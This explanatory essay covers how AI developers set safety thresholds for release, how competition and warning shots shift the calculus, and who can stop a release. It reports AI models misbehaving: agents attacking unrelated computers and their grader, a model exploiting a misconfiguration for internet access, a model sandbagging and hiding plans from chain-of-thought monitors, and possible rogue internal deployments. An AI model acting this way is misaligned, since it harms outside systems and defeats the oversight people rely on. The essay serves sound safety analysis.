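# Safety thresholds for releasing AI models, competitive pressure, and the effect of warning shots

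## What is decided when an AI model is released

When a company builds a new artificial intelligence model, it has to decide who may use it and from what date. Release means making the model available to people outside the developer, either to everyone or to selected users. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that a release can be a bare model, an application built on one, or an online service. The decision matters most at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

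A developer or regulator can require a model to meet a condition, called a safety bar or safety threshold, before its release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, bars the release of a model whose dangerous abilities reach the level "High" until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. "High" is a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability that triggers stricter safeguards or stops a release once a model reaches it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's higher level, "Critical", for cybersecurity.

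A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model without removing the model's ability to cause harm. One example is a misuse classifier, a separate program that screens what people ask of a model and blocks requests that look dangerous, such as preparation for a cyberattack. The model could still help with the attack, but fewer people can get it to do so. Safeguards can determine when a model is released. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's latest model. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei wrote that its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require.

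### Where a developer can hold back

General release is the last of several points at which a developer can stop. The earliest is the training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer can delay a run or halt it partway. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration because it is hard to make such an argument as rigorous for an AI model as for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

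One reason to hold back this early, before anyone is using the model, is that someone could steal the weights and would then have the model. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, observes that this makes training harder to undo than anything that follows it. A company can end the risks from use by withdrawing the model from customers or telling its own staff to stop using it, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist.

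The rest of the answer is misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue ends or use means that its developer did not intend. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) recounts a July 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. A group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked outside computers that had nothing to do with their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. A model can act this way before its training ends. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

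During or after a model's training, its developer begins to use it internally for training, testing or research. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this period usually lasts weeks or months. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses the term "privileged tasks" for work that a model may do inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the systems the company runs on.

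During internal use, an employee could misuse a model, and a misaligned agent could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists reduced safeguards, expanded permissions and minimal visibility from outside as common features of internal use, and these conditions make both risks more likely. Developers sometimes delay internal use. Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, and Johnson reports that the company will experiment with a two-week wait before using frontier models to train future ones.

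A developer can also offer the model only to selected users. The main argument for this comes from computer security, where the same model can help a software company repair a flaw or a criminal exploit it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats the choice as a game between an AI lab, a defender and an adversary. Public release gives the new model to both the defender and the adversary, while a selective "pre-release" gives it to the defender and leaves the adversary one model generation behind. The researchers solved the game for each step in a series of successive models, drawing the uncertain quantities at random 150 times per step. Pre-release was the lab's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws. This share was highest for the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the largest jump in offensive ability, where the median head start was 12 rounds of the game.

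That result depends on the adversary staying a generation behind, which would no longer hold after a leak or another company's release of a comparable model. Still, Anthropic made this kind of choice for Mythos. Constantin (2026) reported in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* that Amodei later said the company had held the model back for four months.

General release opens the model to everyone, so large numbers of strangers could misuse it. How much control the developer keeps depends on the form of release. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can watch for misuse, add safeguards later or withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers cannot recall these open-weight models, that users can more easily remove the safeguards,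 and that people can run the models where nobody is monitoring. There are also options in between, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists four choices for a lab's release committee: hosted access, pre-release to selected users, weights with safeguards built in, or no release of weights.

### Why a bar at release comes late

Safety testing in most industries happens just before a product goes on sale. Carmakers crash-test cars and drug companies run clinical trials, and this works because the main danger is to the customer. METR argues that powerful AI models are different, since possessing one or using it internally can put the public at risk. A test just before release comes too late to prevent earlier theft of the model's weights, or misuse by employees and sabotage by AI agents during internal use. METR compares AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which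 must have strong security long before anything leaves the building. It still considers testing before release probably necessary, but not sufficient.

When METR published this argument in January 2025, it rested mostly on what could happen, but by late 2026 there were actual cases. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) notes that the models behind the Hugging Face attack were unreleased. No safety threshold for release would therefore have prevented the attack. An Anthropic spokesperson made the general point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

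A safety threshold that applies only at release can even shift risk inside the company. A developer whose model fails the threshold can still use it for its own research, out of public view, and build the next model with its help. Mills reports that people at both Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a large gap between internal and public models would leave society less able to understand and react to what is coming, and would concentrate power in fewer hands. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that if a company uses its best systems to speed up AI research, its internal choices determine which models the public gets later, and how soon.

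Some company policies now apply before release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches "Critical", whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's safeguards between research, use by employees and release to outsiders. EconoTimes reports that a model must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage. Outsiders have few ways to check how such reviews go. Companies have become more open about their external releases in recent years, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that far less is known about how they decide on internal use.

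### Weighing the gain against the harm

At each of these points, the developer faces roughly the same comparison between the benefit of going ahead now instead of later and the expected harm that waiting would avoid. Expected harm is the chance of serious harm multiplied by its size.

The benefit of releasing a model includes revenue, the model's value to users, and not falling behind competitors. Falling behind can be expensive. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to set off a race. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that he thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". A delay can also hurt the public, for example when outside safety researchers have to work with older models.

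For harm from misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) offers a formula, which it applies to each way of carrying out an attack:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The harm due to AI is the total across these routes, minus what attackers would have done without AI. The paper then multiplies this by a factor for the form of release. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, access for trusted users as less than 1, and open weights can count as more than 1. This factor is a simplification and covers only misuse. The damage from a misaligned model that escapes during testing doesn't depend on how many customers have access.

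Estimating these quantities is much harder than estimating next quarter's sales. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI abilities change quickly while evidence about their effects accumulates slowly, so a society that waits for conclusive evidence may be vulnerable in the meantime.

Some invented figures show how the comparison works. Suppose that releasing today instead of in six weeks would earn a developer an extra $300 million. Suppose also that a serious accident would cost $20 billion, and that its chance is 2% with a release today and 1% after six more weeks of work on safeguards. Waiting then avoids 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, and the developer releases today. (If it counted only a tenth of the damage as its own loss, waiting would be worth just $20 million to it.)

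A safety bar caps the harm term. If the bar in this example were a 1% chance of an accident, then as long as it stayed in place, the developer would have to wait the six weeks no matter how much it stood to earn.

Competition mainly changes how much a company gains by releasing a model. If a competitor is about to launch a similar model, going first might be worth $1 billion instead of $300 million, which weakens the case for waiting even though the model is no safer. When every company reasons like this, the result can be a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their safety standards because the others do or might. For example, one company might cut its testing from eight weeks to four, and the others follow so as not to launch last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that this pressure is real but argues that a race to the top is possible, in which companies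 raise their standards to win staff, customers or public trust.

A rival's release can also reduce the harm attributed to releasing a new model. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, one more model adds little risk. Specialists call this added risk marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that many small increases can add up to an unacceptable total, even if each looks minor compared with the previous model. It proposes setting a tolerable level of risk first and measuring the increases against that.

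A warning shot affects the estimate of harm. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that people use the term inconsistently. Some writers count an event as a warning shot only if it changes policy, which would make it true by definition that warning shots change decisions. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* separates whether a warning shot will occur from whether it will be "successful", meaning that it leads to effective action. Here the term means any failure short of catastrophe that gives evidence of a greater danger to come, whether or not anybody acts on it. Amodei sees the Hugging Face incident as such a failure. It hurt no one and cost little, but he believes that a group of agents with the same misalignment and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage.

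A warning shot changes what people believe about the danger but leaves the danger itself unchanged. Suppose that, after one, the developer in the example puts the chance of an accident at 8% if it releases today and 4% if it waits six weeks. Waiting avoids $800 million of expected harm, well above the $300 million gain from releasing today, so the developer waits. If a rival were about to launch and $1 billion were at stake, it would still release today. If it were bound by the 1% bar, however, it could not, and even waiting six weeks would no longer be enough.

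## How a safety bar is set

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants work to single-number bars like the 1% in that example. AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds and safety cases instead. The choice affects what evidence a developer has to produce, who judges it and what happens when it is unclear.

### A numerical limit on risk

A numerical limit sets how often a particular harm may happen. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe accept a type of failure that would destroy a passenger jet only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

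Nobody can watch a new aircraft fly for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the rate from the aircraft's parts. They list the failures that could bring the plane down, work out which combinations of broken parts would cause each one, and estimate from laboratory tests and service records how often each part breaks. Suppose a plane crashes only if two control systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, and the design meets the limit. The manufacturer does this analysis and the regulator checks it. If the calculated rate is too high, or the regulator doubts that the failures are independent, it does not certify the aircraft.

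This method is hard to apply to an AI model because engineers can't divide the model's weights into parts with known failure rates. Much of the danger also comes from people who deliberately look for weaknesses, a threat that hydraulic pumps don't face. A developer could still fill in the formula for expected harm from misuse (attempts, chance of success, harm per success), but most of the inputs would be expert guesses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish safety frameworks, but none gives a number for the chance of catastrophe it will accept.

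### What a clean test record proves

A developer could instead test the whole model many times and count the failures. Suppose it runs *n* independent tests, drawn from the ways people will really use the model, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a record this clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

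(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean tests, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than 1% of the time. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tests. If one test fails, the total number needed rises to about 474,000.

At a billion uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 allows 10,000 failures daily. The true number could be far smaller, since 3/*n* is only an upper bound. To show that the model fails less than once a day at that scale, the developer would need three billion clean tests. Whether 10,000 failures a day is tolerable depends on what counts as a failure, which could be anything from a wrong football score to a working attack on hospital computers.

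The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that requests are drawn at random. If the 300,000 tests are rewordings of the same hundred questions, they are not independent and provide much weaker evidence. Attackers also do not choose their requests at random. If one phrasing in 100,000 gets past the safeguards, an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it with others.

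For misuse, developers therefore test with requests designed to break the safeguards, and the failure rates are much higher. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving help it should refuse), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds classifiers and other checks behind the model's own refusals. If a classifier stopped 99% of what the model let through, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these attempts would succeed. But as with the two control systems in the aircraft, multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and attackers look for requests that get past both.

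### Capability thresholds and required safeguards

A developer can use a capability threshold to set a bar without estimating a failure rate. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, describes the basic form as a statement that training a model with a certain ability isn't safe unless certain protections are in place. Below that level of ability, those protections aren't necessary.

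OpenAI first describes how a model could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It then works out what ability the model would need. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model is "High" if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

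Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can accept the results or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attacks by outside experts. It then judges all the evidence together, so a score above the chosen level does not automatically mean the model is treated as having reached the threshold.

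If the group decides that the model has reached High, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, how well the safeguards performed in tests and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A High rating blocks a release only if the safeguards are also found not to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

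A capability threshold is easier to apply than a numerical limit on risk, because testers can check whether a model helps a novice with a laboratory problem much more easily than they can estimate the yearly chance of an attack. But it takes judgement to decide whether a model has reached the threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. If testers wrongly place a model below the threshold, nobody has to show that its safeguards work.

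### Safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case covers a system only in a particular context. An argument that a model is safe on the company's own servers, with monitoring, does little to show that publishing its weights would be safe.

A safety case begins with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. For a model with strong hacking abilities, the main claim might be that a public release will not make a major cyberattack significantly more likely. It could rest on these supporting claims:

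- Attackers can't get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and other programs block what it lets through. The evidence would be the results of jailbreak tests.
- If someone does get through, monitoring will catch them before they do serious damage. The evidence would be trials in which testers act as attackers and the company measures how long detection takes.
- The model won't launch attacks of its own accord. The evidence would be tests of its behaviour and limits on what it can reach.

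A reviewer then looks for gaps. Suppose the monitoring relies on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If the model can leave incriminating plans out of that text, the evidence no longer supports the claim, and the developer has to delay the release until it finds better evidence or adds another safeguard.

The main advantage of a safety case over a capability threshold is that missing evidence counts against release. Under a threshold, a model can go ahead if it shows no dangerous ability in tests. But developers usually write their own safety cases and want them to succeed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and concludes that third parties should probably decide which arguments are adequate.

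### The company frameworks now in force

In practice, companies combine these methods, typically by using a capability threshold to determine when the developer has to make a safety argument. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, requires a safety case before the external release of a model that reaches a "Critical Capability Level". The framework also has lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant but less severe risks, which require a risk assessment but not a full safety case.

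OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and is the oldest of the three. In May 2026, the company confirmed that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), and in August it announced that it would revise the framework to cover training and release together.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
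| Thresholds | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with new ones; sabotage by misaligned models; automated research | Critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research; tracked levels for weapons and for stealth |
| What crossing one requires | High: security during development and, for most risks, safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Protections that vary by threshold, plus published analysis of the risks | A finding that the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety case at critical levels |
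| Who decides | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| Does "cannot rule out" count as crossing? | Yes in practice, in August 2026 | No general rule | Only in the definition of the stealth level |

The companies' thresholds overlap less than they appear to in the table. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cybersecurity, the area in which Astra reached Critical. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but at its High level, OpenAI requires only better security against theft, with no additional safeguards on use. Google DeepMind assesses remaining misuse risk only for external release, but for AI research and stealth, it also assesses internal uses that it considers high-risk.

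Anthropic's policy is the hardest to interpret as a safety bar. For each threshold, it lists what the company plans to do and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for some thresholds, but does not promise to follow all the recommendations if other companies don't.

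Anthropic does commit to delaying development and release in two situations, both involving models that could replace all its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads its competitors. It will then wait until it can make the strong argument, unless it loses the lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in other situations.

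All three companies also allow themselves to consider rivals' models. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first conclude that this does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind can count an equally capable public model with weaker safeguards as evidence that a release adds little risk. If such reasoning plays a major role in Anthropic's decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must approve the risk report.

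Outside reviewers have focused on how much of this the companies judge for themselves. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, makes a similar point about self-reporting. Still, GovAI would rather a company be honest about the limits of its policy than make commitments it won't keep.

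### When a company cannot rule out danger

Test results often land near a threshold. Suppose that a model completes 8 of 20 difficult hacking tasks, and that completing 10 would indicate danger. With better tools, it might have completed 12. The company will sometimes delay a harmless model if it treats an uncertain result like this as crossing the threshold, but waiting for proof means it will sometimes release a dangerous one.

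OpenAI's written framework leaves such cases to the Safety Advisory Group, but the company has acted before it was certain. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI tightened security around the model and paused internal activities that did not meet the new requirements, more than three weeks before it settled on a Critical rating. It did not pause everything, though the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the framework did not yet specify those safeguards.

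One Google DeepMind threshold, the tracked level for stealth, is reached when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Each critical level instead has a safety margin, in the form of an "alert threshold" designed to give warning before a model reaches that level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses it more closely, and may then add safeguards or decide that the model is still far from danger and move the alert threshold.

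Anthropic's 2024 policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold, so doubt counted against the model. The present policy has no such general rule, but doubt still carries some weight under its wording. The sabotage threshold is met if a widely trusted AI system could plausibly cause lasting damage. For automated research, the company can act on an expected doubling of the rate of progress before observing it.

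The difficulty had already come up in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, taking some of the precautions without declaring the threshold crossed.

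### Why tests can understate the risk

A test shows what a model did with particular instructions and tools. Someone with more patience or better software may get more out of the same model. Specialists call drawing out a model's full ability *elicitation*. Repetition alone can make a large difference. If a model solves a hacking task in 5% of independent attempts, a test with one attempt will probably record a failure, but an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

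OpenAI tries to avoid underestimating a model by testing it with the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. Not every developer has gone this far. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies, seven of which address elicitation (drawing out a model's full abilities) in their policies. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

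Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and could then behave well only during the test or deliberately perform badly to hide an ability (*sandbagging*). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought. These experiments show that the model can hide what it is doing, but not that it tends to do so unprompted. In other tests, OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

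Running more tests does not solve this problem, because a model that recognises every test and behaves well in all of them will produce 300,000 clean results whatever its failure rate in real use. OpenAI's framework says that if a model sandbags, testers should find a method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. This is sensible but works only if someone notices the sandbagging.

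Test conditions can also differ from those of actual use. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. But the agents were running a research evaluation without those safeguards, so good results for the products' safeguards were little evidence of how safe OpenAI's models were in its own research environment.

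OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. It gave models very difficult hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is strong evidence that Astra behaves better in that situation. The upper limit it places on Astra's failure rate depends on the number of tests. By the 3/*n* rule, even 300 clean runs would leave open a rate of up to 1%. An agent working for days with a customer's passwords may also meet temptations that nobody thought to test.

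Tests can also overstate what a model can do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The follow-up supported the original finding, but a developer with only the first score could not have known whether the model had the skill or remembered the answers.

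### How high the bar should be

The case for a very high bar starts with the size of the worst outcome. About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a 1% chance to 80 million. The risk also builds up over repeated releases. If each of 20 releases carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%. Most of the people exposed to this risk have no say in whether a model is released. And if tests tend to understate the risk, a bar may be less strict in practice than it looks.

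Critics of such a bar can reply that nobody knows how to measure a one-in-a-million chance of an event that has never happened. Requiring companies to prove it might block every frontier model, including safe ones, or encourage companies to invent a reassuring number. This is a good argument against relying on the number alone, but aircraft makers can't observe their target rate directly either, and they meet the bar by analysing the design. A demand for strong evidence also wouldn't have to stop every model. Anthropic notes that an early argument that a model poses little risk of sabotage can be fairly simple and rest mainly on what the model is unable to do. The demand becomes hard to meet only as models become capable of the harm, which is when advocates of a high bar think developers should slow down.

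The opposing argument is that delay also does harm. Google DeepMind says that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". For models that can greatly assist cyberattacks, it judges that the benefits of the highest levels of security against theft probably don't outweigh the harm to innovation, because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including work to defend computer systems.

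The strength of this argument depends heavily on the harm in question. Suppose a model would speed up medical research so much that 5,000 more people would die for each month its release was delayed. If the danger is an accident that would kill 10,000 people, a month's wait saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than 50 percentage points. If the danger is extinction, lowering the chance by 1 in 1.6 million is enough. Two people who weigh lives the same way can therefore disagree completely about a release if one of them doesn't believe the model could cause anything worse than the accident.

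Supporters of a high bar can also answer that delayed benefits mostly still arrive, while some harms are permanent. But those benefits come too late for a patient who dies waiting, so it matters how much of the benefit a developer can provide without a general release. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give cybersecurity defenders wider access later. Adding safeguards can also be better than delaying release. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of training and evaluation uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If that kind of monitoring works well enough to meet the bar, the company can pay for more computing instead of making patients wait.

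## Who can stop a release

A safety threshold has little force if the people who want the release can waive it. Several groups have some say over a release: the company's leaders, outside evaluators, state officials who collect safety reports, courts that award damages and, in the European Union, a regulator that can order a model off the market. They are listed roughly from least to most powerful, but the more powerful ones tend to act later.

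### Executives and directors

At OpenAI and Anthropic, senior executives make the final decision to release a model. They know more than anyone outside the company because they can see every test result, including unpublished ones. They can also act fastest. Amodei delayed Anthropic's latest model by six weeks without needing a court or regulator.

But the same executives are also responsible for revenue, and the most they usually risk by overriding a safety objection is losing their jobs. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but directors depend on executives for most of what they know about a model, and staff and investors can force the board to reverse a dismissal. In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days the company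 had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

A company can also change its rules, since it wrote them. Anthropic may have had good reasons for dropping its general rule that doubt counts against a model, but no outsider had to approve the change.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026, the US government tried to strengthen these internal checks without passing a law. President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the commitments are voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

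- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It should also make sure that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
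- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the company's teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

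The fourth layer could help with one weakness of boards, because directors would hear from an auditor as well as the executives. But none of the layers requires an auditor's approval before a release. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a model a week later and receive the audit in the summer. It could also choose a sympathetic auditor, or set internal standards that it already meets.

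The accord carries no legal penalty for breaking its terms. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. In *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) describes the vice president praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that ignored the deadlines would lose some goodwill in Washington. The signatories also agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

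### Outside evaluators

Some developers already invite outsiders to examine a model before its release. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research, under an unpaid agreement. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access to the model. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

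An evaluator in this position can refuse to sign a misleading summary, which might embarrass the developer but can't delay the release. A developer that expects bad results can give the evaluator less time, ask a narrower question, or not invite the evaluator at all.

An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer for a long period, has much better access and can see roughly what an employee can see. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, whether or not its rivals did the same. Their job is to check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and the finished models. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with them.

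Continuing access matters because much of the danger comes before release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier study for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR thought it plausible that agents in internal use had the motive and the ability to set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating without any human's knowledge. An evaluator who saw only the models that companies were about to release would have had little chance of discovering this.

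### Can evaluators stay independent?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it and backs the requirement with the threat of enormous fines. Without such backing, he expects evaluators to end up serving the AI companies they are supposed to check. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

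Karpf's argument is mostly about money. He points to Anthropic's advertisements for entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic and may not want to offend a future employer. He expects the large sum needed to match Anthropic's salaries to come from funders deeply invested in the company. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

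The Enron case fits this argument less well than Karpf suggests. US law required Enron to have its accounts audited, so Andersen did have a legal mandate. But Enron chose its auditor and paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. Bank supervision can fail too. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. An evaluator's independence therefore depends not only on a legal mandate, but also on who pays it and whether it is willing to use its power.

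METR's work at Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is a useful test. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

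METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This bears directly on Anthropic's safety threshold for automated research, which concerns a doubling of the rate of progress. METR looked at Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of what models can do. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

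Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

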